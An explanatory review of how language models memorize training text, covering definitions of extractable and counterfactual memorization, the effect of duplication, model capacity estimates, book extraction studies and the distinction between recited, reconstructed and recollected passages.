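# Memorization in language models, from repeated text through facts to reasoning

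## What counts as memorization, recall and reasoning

A language model is a program that continues text, trained on a very large collection of web pages, books and computer code. It can recite parts of that collection word for word, which researchers call verbatim memorization. It can also state facts without being given a source (its parametric knowledge), add numbers, and work through problems that appear nowhere in the collection. Reasoning here means applying rules or steps to the case at hand to reach an answer the model had not stored.

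Researchers have not settled how sharply these abilities differ. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025), Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues at the AI research company Goodfire place them on one spectrum, from pure memorization to pure reasoning, and argue that the order is visible in the model's weights. If they are right, developers might be able to remove private, copyrighted or dangerous content from a model while keeping its general ability to solve problems.

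### How a language model produces text

The model receives text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, it outputs an estimated probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. As *Failure by Interference* (2025) describes, the program then either draws a token at random according to those probabilities or takes the most likely one. It adds the token to the text and repeats the calculation.

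Greedy decoding always picks the most likely next token. It gives the same continuation every time, which is convenient for experiments on memorization, but it doesn't show how probable that continuation was. Suppose a model gives each of the next 50 tokens of a passage a probability of 90%. Greedy decoding reproduces the passage on every attempt, while sampling each token according to its probability reproduces it about once in 200 attempts, because the probability of the whole passage is 0.9 to the power of 50, or roughly 0.5%.

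A language model stores everything it retains from training in its weights, which are adjustable numbers. Even a small modern model has about a billion of them. At each position in the training text, the model assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next. The loss measures how low that probability was, and each training step adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss. The model learns a licence text, the capital of France and the procedure for carrying a digit all in this way, so a correct answer does not show whether the model recited text, recalled a fact or applied a procedure.

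Most language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar blocks. At every token position, a transformer keeps a long list of numbers, and each block adds to that list twice. First, attention heads add information they read from the lists at the current and earlier positions, which moves information from one token to another. The MLP layer, also called the feed-forward layer, then works on each position separately (*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, 2026). After the last block, the model converts the list at the final position into probabilities for the next token. In "The capital of France is", only attention heads can bring what the model associates with "France" to the position of "is". Many researchers think the MLP layers hold much of the factual knowledge, and Merullo and colleagues edited those layers.

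### Two definitions of memorization

The standard test comes from Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*. A string *s* is extractable with *k* tokens of context if there is a *k*-token string *p* such that the training data contains *p* followed by *s*, and the model outputs exactly *s* when prompted with *p* under greedy decoding. In their example, the training data contains "My phone number is 555-6789", and the number is extractable if the model continues "My phone number is" with those digits. Researchers choose the lengths. Carlini and colleagues required 50 matching tokens, about 25 words, while *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (2024) uses 32 tokens of prompt and 32 of continuation.

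Under this definition, a passage counts as extractable regardless of why the model got it right. For example, a web page in the training data might list the whole numbers from 1 to 100. Prompted with "1, 2, 3, 4", a model will very probably continue to 100, so the page is extractable. But a model that had never trained on the page would do the same, because counting is common in other text. Carlini and colleagues checked for this problem by testing GPT-2, an older model with different training data. It completed about 6% of their test passages, compared with 40% for a model of similar size that had trained on them. The passages GPT-2 completed were mostly number sequences, repeated tokens and common phrases.

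Counterfactual memorization deals with the problem by comparing models that trained on a text with models that did not. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define it for a training text *x* as

$$\mathrm{mem}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{S \ni x}\,[M(A(S), x)] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{S' \not\ni x}\,[M(A(S'), x)]$$

Here *S* is a random subset of the training data that includes *x*, and *S′* is one that does not. *A(S)* is the model that results from training on *S*, and *M* is its accuracy on *x*, the share of tokens in *x* that it predicts correctly given the true text before each one. To estimate the two averages, Zhang and colleagues trained 400 small models, each on a random quarter of about two million documents, so around 100 models had trained on any given document and 300 had not. A news item printed in capital letters scored 0.65, meaning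 that models trained on it correctly predicted 65 percentage points more of its tokens than the other models did. A stock-options notice that a website had generated from a template scored 0.036.

The page of numbers has a counterfactual score close to zero because models predict it almost perfectly whether or not they trained on it. It is extractable but not counterfactually memorized. A much-copied software licence can also score close to zero, because a model that missed one copy has trained on others. A text can also have a high counterfactual score without being extractable. If training on a news report raises a model's accuracy on it from 40% to 80%, the report scores high, but the model still gets one token in five wrong and will not recite it.

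Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, treat the counterfactual score as a causal effect. They point out that extraction tests implicitly assume a model would have a negligible chance of producing the text without training on it. This assumption is safe for a phone number but wrong for a counting sequence, which a model can continue without having seen that sequence. Extraction tests are still popular because they require only one model, while the counterfactual test requires hundreds.

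In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained a model, collected the passages it could complete, deleted them from the data and trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed about 40% of them. Some were patterns such as counting, and others had near-copies that the deletion had missed. When the researchers also deleted partial matches, the model completed only about 1%. This suggests that near-copies explain most of the 40%, though such a broad filter will also have removed many other number lists. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) repeated the experiment as one of ten that shared a single training run. Their model completed 74.4% of the test sequences without having seen any of them verbatim.

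Long verbatim matches are good evidence of memorization, but short ones need to be compared with the match rate on text the model hasn't seen. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) compared Wikipedia passages from a model's training data with passages from entries dated after its training ended. For continuations of 10 tokens, the model matched 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the later ones. For 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the single match among the later passages turned out to be text that was in the training data.

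Cooper and colleagues also found a lot of memorized text that no one could extract in practice. They scored *The Da Vinci Code* in 50-token stretches with the model Llama 3.1 70B. Stretches covering 68.5% of the novel had a higher probability than any original stretch of a later book by the same author, but only 12.3% of the novel would come out verbatim within 100,000 attempts. They propose to reserve "extractable memorization" for text that passes both tests.

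### Why the classifier picture does not carry over

Experiments with image classifiers show a clear contrast between memorizing and inferring. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced every label in CIFAR10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, with a random one. No rule connects the pictures to such labels, so a network can get them right only by storing them one by one. One network learned the random labels for all of the training pictures, but scored 9.78% on new pictures, which is about chance. When trained on the true labels, the same network also fitted all its training pictures, and scored 85.75% on new ones. On ImageNet, which has a thousand categories and about a million pictures, a larger network fitted 95.2% of the random labels.

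Merullo and colleagues call the distinction between storage and inference in classifiers "stark and exhaustive", which slightly overstates it. A classifier gets random labels right by storing them and new pictures right by inference, but a correct answer on a truly labelled training picture could come from either. A network with room for a million random labels also has room for true ones, and training accuracy is perfect in both cases. Vitaly Feldman proposed the counterfactual formula to address this problem for labels, and Zhang and colleagues later adapted it to text. Networks can also store some labels and infer others. When the 2016 experiment randomized only some of the labels, the networks still fitted every training picture, and their accuracy on new pictures fell steadily as the share of random labels rose.

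Language models blur the contrast further, because a single passage can call on both abilities. A news report is mostly grammar and stock phrases that any model can predict, with a few names and figures that the model must have been trained on. Models also learn content apart from its wording. Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, gave models the opening of a function from their training data, then compared the behaviour of the models' code with that of the original on about ten inputs. For between 0.3% and 3.4% of the functions they selected, the code behaved equivalently but was worded so differently that a text comparison would miss the match, while a similar model without exposure to the original code failed to reproduce the behaviour. In these cases the models had kept the logic of a particular program but not its text,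 which is neither recitation nor reasoning from general principles.

### Four examples

Reciting a software licence is a clear case of verbatim memorization. The MIT License, which appears at the top of many source files, begins "Permission is hereby granted, free of charge". A model that continues with the exact text must have stored the wording, because legal knowledge and logic aren't enough to derive it.

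A model can also store a fact, such as the capital of France, without storing a particular sentence. It can then give the answer in several languages and in phrasings that were not in its training data. "What is the capital of France?" on its own is a closed-book question, because the model must answer from its weights. If the prompt includes an encyclopedia article on France, the question becomes open-book, because the model can find the answer in the article. This fact hardly counts as memorized on the counterfactual measure, since deleting any one document leaves thousands that mention Paris. Zhang and colleagues intended this, because their score is meant to pick out what psychologists call episodic memory, which holds particular events, rather than semantic memory, which holds general knowledge.

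It is unclear what a model remembers when it solves a two-digit sum such as 47 + 36. There are only 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers, so a table of answers would fit easily into a billion weights. A procedure for adding digits and carrying would give the same results, as would a mixture of the two. Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, a plain-language account of the spectrum proposal, compares this to people relying on multiplication tables for mental arithmetic.

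The last example is a puzzle in an invented language whose rules are in the prompt. Merullo and colleagues used one called Boar Etruscan, a relative of Pig Latin, the children's game that moves the start of each word to its end and adds a syllable. The model cannot have stored the translation of a new sentence into a language that first appears in the prompt. It uses English vocabulary and some general ability to apply a stated rule, both learned in training. Familiarity may still matter, though. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), the source of Boar Etruscan, compares versions of these games, some of them much more common on the web than others. The version made a statistically significant difference when GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 encoded text, but not when they decoded it.

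### The spectrum as three separate claims

The spectrum proposal contains three claims, and evidence for one of them is not automatically evidence for the rest.

The degree claim is that behaviours lie on a scale of how much they depend on particular training texts. Reciting the licence depends on one exact wording, naming the capital depends on many texts that agree on a fact, and solving the puzzle depends on no text in particular. The claim would be false if behaviours fell into two groups with nothing in between. It would also mean little if a model answered some sums from memory and computed others, because the position of "arithmetic" on the scale would then be an average of two different processes.

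The mechanism claim is that these differences correspond to different mechanisms in the model, or to different weight directions. A weight direction is a particular combination of changes to the entries of a weight matrix, the grid of numbers through which a layer transforms its input. The degree claim could be true even if the mechanism claim is false, since a model might store licences and rules of logic mixed together in the same weights. Merullo and colleagues found that deleting certain directions hurt recitation most and logical puzzles least. But they concede that those directions might hold precise and sophisticated mechanisms rather than memorized items. Ranking tasks by how easily their mechanisms are disrupted could produce much the same order as ranking them by how much they rely on memorization.

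The claim that matters most in practice is that developers can remove one end of the spectrum without harming the other. Goodfire connects this claim to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's wish to remove some of a model's knowledge and keep a "cognitive core". Separate weight directions would help but would not be enough. A model that plans a chemical synthesis reasons with facts about chemicals, so removing those facts may ruin the plan even if the model keeps every rule of inference. The removal also has to last. Merullo and colleagues do not claim to have erased memories completely, and they expect some of the suppressed text to resurface after further training.

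## How repetition in the training data produces verbatim recall

A language model is far more likely to recite a passage that appears many times in its training data than one that appears once. Training on each copy adjusts the weights to make the same sequence of tokens more likely. The number of copies needed for recall depends on the size of the model, the amount of other training text, when the copies appear in training, and what the researcher counts as recall.

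### The first measurements

Web text contains a lot of repetition. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) searched four standard datasets for it. In C4, a cleaned collection of English web pages, they found one 61-word sentence about wedding designs 61,036 times, even though its creators had already removed repeated paragraphs from the dataset. Much of the other repetition came from machine-generated pages that differed only in the names of places, products or dates.

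Lee and colleagues wrote two tools to remove repeated text from C4, a collection of web pages. One deleted repeats of strings of at least 50 tokens that occurred in more than one document, which made up 7.18% of C4's tokens. The other deleted whole documents that closely resembled another document, about 3% of the collection. They then trained three models with 1.5 billion weights each, one on the original data and one on each cleaned version, and had each model write 100,000 texts without a prompt. After one pass through the original data, 1.926% of the tokens a model wrote belonged to a 50-token string copied from C4. The figure was 0.138% after exact deletion and 0.189% after document deletion, a drop of at least tenfold. The models trained on cleaned data predicted text from other sources at least as well as the model trained on the original.

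Since these models differed only in their training data, the drop is strong evidence that repetition causes recitation. Carlini and colleagues then measured how recitation rises with the duplicate count. They tested the GPT-Neo models, which range from 125 million to 6 billion weights and trained on the Pile, a public collection of 825 gigabytes. Heavily repeated passages are rare in a random sample, so the researchers sorted passages into narrow bands by duplicate count, from 2 to about 900, and took 1,000 from each band. The extractable share rose log-linearly with the duplicate count *n*:

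$$\text{extractable share} \approx a + b \log n$$

Each doubling of the number of copies adds about the same number of percentage points to the share of test passages the model completes, so going from 2 copies to 4 adds about as much as going from 200 to 400. The share also rose by 19 percentage points for every tenfold increase in model size. It rose with prompt length too, and the largest model completed 33% of the passages from 50 tokens of context and 65% from 450.

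These percentages come from a sample chosen to contain a lot of repeated text. Carlini and colleagues estimated that the largest model could recite at least 1% of the whole Pile, not counting text that GPT-2 could also recite without having trained on the Pile.

Repetition predicted recall less consistently in other model families. T5 models, which train by restoring deleted words, found passages with 138 to 158 copies easier to memorize than passages with 159 to 196, apparently because the less repeated group was mostly blank space. The OPT models had trained on a deduplicated dataset that overlapped with the Pile. Even the OPT model with 66 billion weights reproduced less of the Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo model did, and the researchers could not tell whether this was because the OPT data was cleaner or because it was different.

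Results like these are hard to interpret because people and websites do not copy text at random. Licences and boilerplate are repeated often, but they are also easy to predict, and models may recall them through a separate mechanism. To isolate the effect of repetition, researchers have to control how many times each text is duplicated.

### Texts inserted a known number of times

Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of repetition at a realistic scale in *Hubble*, a suite of open models. Its eight core models have 1 billion or 8 billion weights and were trained on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. Each combination of model size and token count has a standard model, trained on ordinary web text, and a perturbed model, trained on the same text with extra passages inserted between documents. These passages include excerpts from old books and recent Wikipedia articles, invented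 biographies, chats and benchmark questions. The researchers randomly assigned each passage to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, after removing matching documents from the web text so that the counts would be accurate. All the insertions made up 0.08% of the smaller corpus.

The number of copies needed for recall depended on the test. A single copy of a benchmark question raised accuracy on three of the benchmarks. After four copies, models began to assign a higher probability to the inserted version of a sentence than to a paraphrase of it. In the 8-billion-weight model trained on the smaller corpus, four copies of a Wikipedia passage lowered the loss by a statistically significant amount, but word-for-word continuation began to rise only at 16 copies. With 16 copies of a biography, the same model could supply a missing personal detail with nearly 100% accuracy if the prompt contained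 the rest of the biography, but it did much worse if the prompt contained only the person's name.

Sixteen copies of a text amount to one copy about every 6 billion tokens in the 100-billion-token corpus, and one every 31 billion in the larger corpus. At the same duplicate count, the 8-billion-weight model memorized less on nearly every test when trained on the larger corpus. Wei and colleagues conclude that the risk depends on how often a text appears relative to the size of the corpus. Their comparison of two corpus sizes shows that dilution weakens memorization, but it doesn't establish that the ratio is the only factor.

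The timing experiment suggests why dilution works. The researchers trained six more models of 1 billion weights, each with the insertions confined to one part of the run. When all the copies came in the first quarter, the finished model had not memorized them. When they came in the last quarter, it memorized more than a model trained on the same copies spread throughout the run. Snapshots from these runs show that recall of the texts with 256 copies rose as the copies arrived, peaked when they stopped, and then decayed. The size of the training steps shrank tenfold over each run, so late copies changed the weights less, yet they were memorized better. Later training on other text evidently weakens memorization, and a larger corpus puts more of that training between one copy and the next.

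Larger models needed fewer copies. The table gives detection scores for the perturbed models trained on 500 billion tokens. A score is the probability that the model has a lower loss on a randomly chosen inserted text than on a similar text that was never inserted, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Copies | Book passages, 1B model | Book passages, 8B model | Biographies, 1B model | Biographies, 8B model |
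|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.520 | 0.539 | 0.506 | 0.538 |
| 4 | 0.504 | 0.556 | 0.557 | 0.652 |
| 16 | 0.552 | 0.732 | 0.696 | 0.897 |
| 64 | 0.730 | 0.996 | 0.928 | 1.000 |
| 256 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

On book passages, the larger model scored about the same after seeing 16 copies as the smaller model did after 64. Both showed little or no memorization of passages that appeared once.

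Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, trained small models on random strings of 100 binary digits and found that the larger ones needed fewer presentations to memorize a string. The strings contain no language, so this advantage couldn't have come from a better grasp of language, which helps a model predict more of a passage and leaves it less to learn. Greater capacity doesn't explain why a model would learn more from each copy either. The researchers showed some strings far more often than others, and the models memorized the common ones first. The rarer strings, which the models memorized later, took fewer presentations. In the 12-layer models, a string ten times rarer needed about a fifth as many. The models had become better at memorizing through practice, and the improvement continued for longer in larger models.

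When Nguyen and colleagues replaced all the strings with new ones halfway through training, accuracy fell to chance and then recovered faster than it had first risen. Their largest one-layer model, with 57 million weights, memorized some of the new strings after a single presentation. They propose that attention heads learn a reusable way of identifying a string and that the MLP layers store the string itself. As evidence, they put the old MLP weights back into a model since trained on new strings, and it regained some of its accuracy on the old ones. Language models may work the same way, but the experiment doesn't test that.

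### Near-duplicates

Duplicate counts usually include only exact copies, so they understate how often a passage appears in the training data. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) measured how much inexact copies contribute. They wrote 100 artificial sequences of 100 tokens, placed ten copies of each in a public-domain book, and further trained a model with 1.3 billion weights on the books. In some runs the ten copies were identical, while in others nine had some tokens replaced at random positions.

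The detection score for the original sequence was 0.90 with ten identical copies and 0.59 with one. Replacing four tokens in each of the other nine copies lowered the score only to 0.87. Replacing 32 tokens, about a third of the sequence, lowered it to 0.68, still clearly above the score for one copy. The model was evidently combining the fragments the copies shared. The experiment was a short run of extra training on an existing model and tested detection rather than recitation, so the figures may not carry over to training from scratch.

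Near-duplicates are common in real data. Among the repeated sequences that Shilov and colleagues collected from the Pile, almost 30% had at least one near-copy that differed in four tokens or fewer, and 10% had as many near-copies as exact ones. For that 10%, the true number of exposures is at least double the exact-duplicate count that studies of the Pile have relied on.

Near-duplicates limit what deduplication can achieve. A tool that deletes repeated strings of 50 tokens will miss two copies of a 100-token passage if a few changed words leave no 50-token string in common. Carlini and colleagues found signs of this in tests of Lee and colleagues' models. Among passages with fewer than 35 copies in the original data, exact deduplication cut the memorized share from 3.6% to 1.2%. It did not help for passages with more than about 100 copies, and the researchers suspected that the tool had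 missed some of those copies.

### Why the shape of the curve depends on the measure

The log-linear curve does not hold for every way of training a model. In *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining*, von Arx and Dieudonné (2026) found a different curve when they changed the order in which a model reads text. They trained two models of 3 billion weights on about 103 billion tokens, including 33,720 book excerpts that appeared between 1 and 128 times. One model read everything from left to right. For the other, they cut each excerpt at two random points and moved the middle part to the end, so that the model learned to fill a gap from the text on both sides. Developers often train models this way so that the models can complete code in the middle of a file.

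The researchers then gave both models 100 tokens from an excerpt and counted the next 32 as extractable if the model gave the whole span a probability of at least 0.1%. Extraction grew roughly logarithmically with the number of copies under left-to-right training and began to level off, while it grew roughly linearly under fill-in-the-middle training. Left-to-right training produced more extractable spans overall, 3,279 against 2,230 out of about 337,000, but the fill-in-the-middle model was ahead at 128 copies. Von Arx and Dieudonné suggest that left-to-right copies repeat the same exercise, while fill-in-the-middle copies split the excerpt at a different place each time and so strengthen many partial reconstructions of it.

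The fill-in-the-middle model also needed more copies to overtake the other model when the span was longer, because the probability of a span is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For a span to reach a probability of 0.1%, its typical token needs a probability of about 81% if the span has 32 tokens and 87% if it has 50. Suppose that more copies steadily raise every token's probability from 80% to 90% and then to 98%. The probability of a 50-token span rises from 0.001% to 0.5% and then to 36%. A test based on loss would show steady improvement, while a test of verbatim recall would show almost nothing at first and then a steep rise. This is probably why Wei and colleagues could detect four copies of a Wikipedia passage in the loss but needed 16 to see a difference in the output.

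Giving partial credit can reverse a comparison between models. The fill-in-the-middle model produced fewer exact spans than the left-to-right model but scored slightly higher on a measure of overlapping words. Results also depend on the choice of passage, since both models recalled the opening of an excerpt much better than a stretch from a random position. They depend on what counts as a match, too. Carlini and colleagues found that 15.8% of the outputs for passages with 100 copies matched the expected continuation, but 32.6% occurred somewhere in the training data.

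### How much text a model can hold

Even a model that met every passage many times would run out of room. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured the limit by training small transformers on random tokens. Random tokens contain no patterns to learn, so a model can only predict them better than chance by storing them. For *N* sequences of *S* tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of *V*, the amount stored is

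$$\text{bits memorized} = N S \log_2 V \;-\; \sum_{i=1}^{N} \bigl(-\log_2 p(x_i)\bigr)$$

The first term is the number of bits needed to write the data out from scratch. The sum is the number needed with the help of the model's predictions, where $p(x_i)$ is the probability the model gives to sequence $x_i$. As the researchers added data, the difference rose and then levelled off. They took the plateau as the model's capacity, which came to about 3.6 bits per weight. Storing each weight with 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83.

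At 3.6 bits per weight, a model with 7 billion weights can hold 25.2 billion bits, or about 3 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion weights that trained on 15 trillion tokens. They estimate that corpus at around 7 terabytes, more than 2,000 times what the 7-billion-weight model can hold. That estimate looks low, because 15 trillion tokens would fill about 38 terabytes at the 127 characters per 50 tokens that Carlini and colleagues measured in the Pile.

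Comparing file sizes underestimates how much text a model can memorize, because a model that knows English doesn't need to store every letter. Suppose its general knowledge of the language leaves 3 bits of uncertainty per token, equivalent to choosing among eight equally likely candidates. Then a capacity of 25.2 billion bits would be enough for 8.4 billion tokens, or 0.06% of the 15 trillion, if the model stored nothing else. But it also has to store grammar, facts and whatever its other abilities require. When Morris and colleagues trained models on real text, memorization of particular passages increased with the size of the dataset until the models' capacity was full. With still more data, the models memorized less and relied more on general patterns.

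By this estimate, the largest GPT-Neo model would have a capacity of 2.7 gigabytes, yet it could recite at least 1% of the Pile, or about 8 gigabytes of text. These figures are compatible because a model needs to store a repeated passage only once, predictable text takes up little room, and the prompt supplies some of the information.

Other experiments give lower capacities. Nguyen and colleagues found 0.5 to 1 bit per weight for their random strings, counting a string as memorized only once the model predicted 90% of its digits. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 for random labels, and *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier estimate of 2 for invented facts. So 3.6 bits per weight is not a fixed property of transformers. At 0.5 bits per weight, a 7-billion-weight model would hold less than half a gigabyte, so it is even clearer that most training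 text can't be stored verbatim.

### Recitation of whole books

A model with limited total capacity can still store particular works in full. A novel of 100,000 words takes up about 75 kilobytes at two tokens per word and 3 bits per token. By Morris and colleagues' estimate of capacity, a thousand such novels would fill 0.24% of a model with 70 billion weights.

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) surveys 200 books and 14 open-weight models. The researchers estimated how likely each model was to reproduce successive 50-token passages of a book verbatim. For many books, the probabilities were low in most models. The largest models had memorized much more of certain other books, and Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B appeared to have memorized most of several and all of a few. High probabilities do not mean that a reader could easily extract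 the whole book, and *The Da Vinci Code* in Llama 3.1 70B is an example.

Some deployed commercial models can also reproduce long passages from books. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) describes tests of fourteen books on four such models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in early 2025, reproduced two copyrighted books, *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and *1984*, almost word for word from beginning to end. More typically, a model produced near-verbatim text from at least part of the first chapter and then departed from the original. The researchers tried most books only once per model, so the results are lower bounds, and the researchers decline to use them to rank the models.

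Models probably reproduce famous books most readily because the web holds many copies and quotations of them, though developers seldom disclose their training data. The Hubble models offer a partial check because Wei and colleagues inserted passages from popular and obscure books into the training data equally often. The 1-billion-weight models memorized both kinds about equally well, and the 8-billion-weight models memorized the popular ones only slightly better.

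## Whether repeated, predictable and rare texts are memorized differently

Models can recite some passages that occur only once or twice in the training data, so repetition doesn't explain all extractable text. Some of these passages are counting sequences or other template text, and others look like ordinary prose. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* divides extractable text into repeated, predictable and rare passages, and proposes that models reproduce each kind differently. Later studies agree that prediction plays a large part, but disagree about whether repeated and rare passages involve different processes.

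### Recitation, reconstruction and recollection

The taxonomy is based on Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 12 billion weights, trained on a deduplicated version of the Pile in which many passages still recur. The researchers started from a public list of the sequences extractable from each model with 32 tokens of context. They classified each sequence first by its duplicate count and then by whether it was template text.

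| Category | Definition | Example | Copies of the example | Share of memorized sequences, 12B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recitation | More than five copies | A biblical list of those who will not inherit the kingdom of God | 175 | 84% |
| Reconstruction | Five copies or fewer, with a repeating or counting pattern | The whole numbers from 181 to 202 | 2 | 3% |
| Recollection | Five copies or fewer, with no such pattern | A Gospel passage about entering through the narrow door | 4 | 13% |

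The shares in the table come from the paper's counts of memorized sequences. The percentages the paper gives for this model, 4.10% for reconstruction and 11.34% for recollection, do not match those counts. In the counts, reconstruction did not jump near the end of training, going from 3.01% of memorized sequences at 86% of the training run to 2.95% at the end. The researchers interpret an apparent jump in this period as a possible breakthrough in handling complex templates.

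From the smallest model to the largest, the number of reconstructed sequences less than doubled, while recited sequences increased about fourfold and recollected ones more than thirteenfold. Even the smallest model could evidently continue a counting sequence, so the larger models' extra capacity mostly helped with text they had to store.

The cutoff of five copies came from comparing the loss on memorized and unmemorized passages. The two groups differed most at six copies and hardly at all among heavily repeated passages. Cutoffs of one and ten copies gave no better predictions overall, so five is a convenient place to divide the data and probably not a point where the model's behavior changes.

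The researchers then fitted a separate statistical model to each category to predict which passages Pythia would memorize. Additional copies made memorization more likely among passages with five copies or fewer, but made almost no difference beyond five. Carlini and colleagues, by contrast, found a log-linear curve in which recall kept rising up to about 900 copies. One likely reason for the difference is that the predictions also used Pythia's loss on each passage. Extra copies lower that loss, so it may already account for their effect. The researchers also fitted a linear effect of the duplicate count, which is a poor fit if each doubling matters equally. The result therefore shows only that, above five copies, the duplicate count adds little to a prediction that already includes the loss. A passage with six hundred copies may still be easier to recall than one with six.

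Other factors also affected the categories differently. Rare passages were less likely to be memorized if they contained rare tokens. Both repeated and rare passages were more likely to be memorized if they had an unusual opening, probably because such an opening leads to only one continuation. This was not true of template text. Predictions based on the three categories were more accurate than predictions that treated all memorized text alike, except for rare passages, where many of those flagged as memorized were not.

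### Passages that seem to need only one exposure

Recollection is the hardest category to explain, since in experiments with inserted text a model usually needs many copies of a passage before it can recite it. Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, examined whether rare passages are really memorized. In a sample of 5,000 sequences, 94% of those memorized by the Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights occurred at least once per 5 million training examples. The researchers read through the remaining 6%.

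Of these rare sequences, 54% were templated texts whose variable content was usually in the prompt. Another 21% were variants of other text, with different spacing, punctuation or wording. Counting and repeating sequences made up 17%, and the last 8% combined common phrases according to a rule that the prompt made clear. Huang and colleagues conclude that the duplicate count was too low in some cases and that the model had not memorized the text in others. A version of the model saved before it was trained on such a sequence could already produce it.

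The researchers also tested single exposures by inserting a new passage into one batch of training data for partly trained Pythia models, then continuing training for 200 steps. Recall peaked 25 to 100 steps after the exposure. At a batch size of 128, the larger model could then reproduce about 12 tokens of an ordinary passage and 5 tokens of one with shuffled tokens. Recall was weaker with larger batches, and Pythia's original training used batches of 1,024, so a model of this size is very unlikely to recite 32 arbitrary tokens after one exposure in normal training. The experiment used only 16 passages and does not rule out such memorization in every model. After a lot of training on random strings, the small transformers studied by Nguyen and colleagues did learn some new strings from a single presentation.

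Shuffled passages were also harder to memorize in most experiments with repeated exposure. This counts against the idea that models memorize odd text most easily because its rare word combinations act as labels. Later versions of the same model predicted language better and memorized longer stretches of both ordinary and shuffled text.

Uncounted near-copies may not explain every case of recollection. In the tests in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, rare passages that closely resembled many others were no more likely to be memorized, and sometimes less likely. Many recollected passages are legal or religious texts, and the researchers suggest that the model has learned small differences between translations of scripture or between numbered versions of a legal text. That would still be memorization of rare wording, but it would rely heavily on common text.

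### How much of a memorized passage is prediction

A model that recites a passage has not necessarily stored every token in it. Huang and colleagues estimated how much was stored by training two copies of a small Pythia model on the same data, except that they inserted extra passages into the data for one copy. The copy trained without those passages correctly predicted about a quarter of the tokens that the other had recited. The share may be higher for ordinary prose, because the sample included shuffled passages, which are nearly impossible to predict. Larger models would probably also predict more.

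To find out how the model produced the remaining tokens, the researchers replaced the list of numbers the model had computed at one position in the prompt with the list from an unrelated text, then checked whether it still produced the memorized token. Some tokens depended only on the text the model had just produced, as when a closing bracket follows from an opening one. Others depended on the prompt, often on its rarer words.

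Huang and colleagues also copied internal states from the model that had seen the passages into the one that had not. This could make the second model produce the next one or two memorized tokens but almost never four, so no single state contained the whole passage. When a transplant into a layer produced the next token, the second model's own version of that layer was good enough in more than half of the cases, even though that model had never trained on the passage. Much of the computation behind recitation was therefore ordinary language processing.

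The same difficulty arises with computer code in a much larger model. Meeus and colleagues compared two versions of OLMo 3, an open model with 32 billion weights, from before and after a late phase of training that included a collection of Python functions. The earlier version completed 1.2% of the functions almost word for word, and the later version completed 1.6%. Testing only the later version would have made the whole 1.6% seem to come from that phase, when the rate was already three-quarters as high before it.

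The 1.2% may reflect earlier exposure as well as prediction, because the collection consists of filtered and rewritten public code and the earlier version may have trained on nearly identical functions. To exclude both explanations, Meeus and colleagues count a function as counterfactually memorized only if the later version reproduces it and the earlier one does not. By this standard, the models they studied had memorized between 0.3% and 1.0% of the functions nearly verbatim. They also found that models more often retained a function's logic in different wording if the training data contained many functions with similar meaning, so repetition seems to matter even when the text varies.

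In prose, prediction accounts for a much larger share of exact matches in short continuations than in long ones. Cooper and colleagues corrected for this in their Wikipedia experiment. They counted a training passage as memorized only if its probability exceeded a threshold that about 0.1% of unseen passages passed, then subtracted that 0.1% from the resulting rate. The corrected rate was 2.64% with 50-token continuations and 1.06% with 10-token ones, although the 10-token ones had produced about ten times as many exact matches.

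### Guessing and recalling

If prediction accounts for so much, the most useful distinction may be between text a model can work out from the prompt and text it has to retrieve. *Guess or Recall?* (Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier, 2025) looked for this distinction in the attention patterns of Pythia models. For each token in a passage, an attention head gives every earlier token a score that determines how much information it takes from that token. The scores for a 64-token passage form a 64 by 64 grid. The researchers trained small image-recognition networks to identify a passage's category from these grids. Good accuracy would suggest that the categories correspond to different ways of using the prompt.

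They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines two quantities. Precision, *P*, is the share of passages placed in a category that really belong there. Recall, *R*, here in a statistical sense unrelated to memory, is the share of the category's passages that the classifier finds. F1 is their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

F1 is high only when both *P* and *R* are high. In Dentan and colleagues' tests, 96,014 of the 144,000 predictions on recollected passages were correct, so *R* was 66.7%. The classifiers also labeled passages from other categories as recollection 56,998 times, which made *P* 62.7%. F1 was therefore 64.7%, the lowest of the four categories (the fourth being text the model had not memorized). When the classifiers mislabeled a recollected passage, they most often labeled it as template text.

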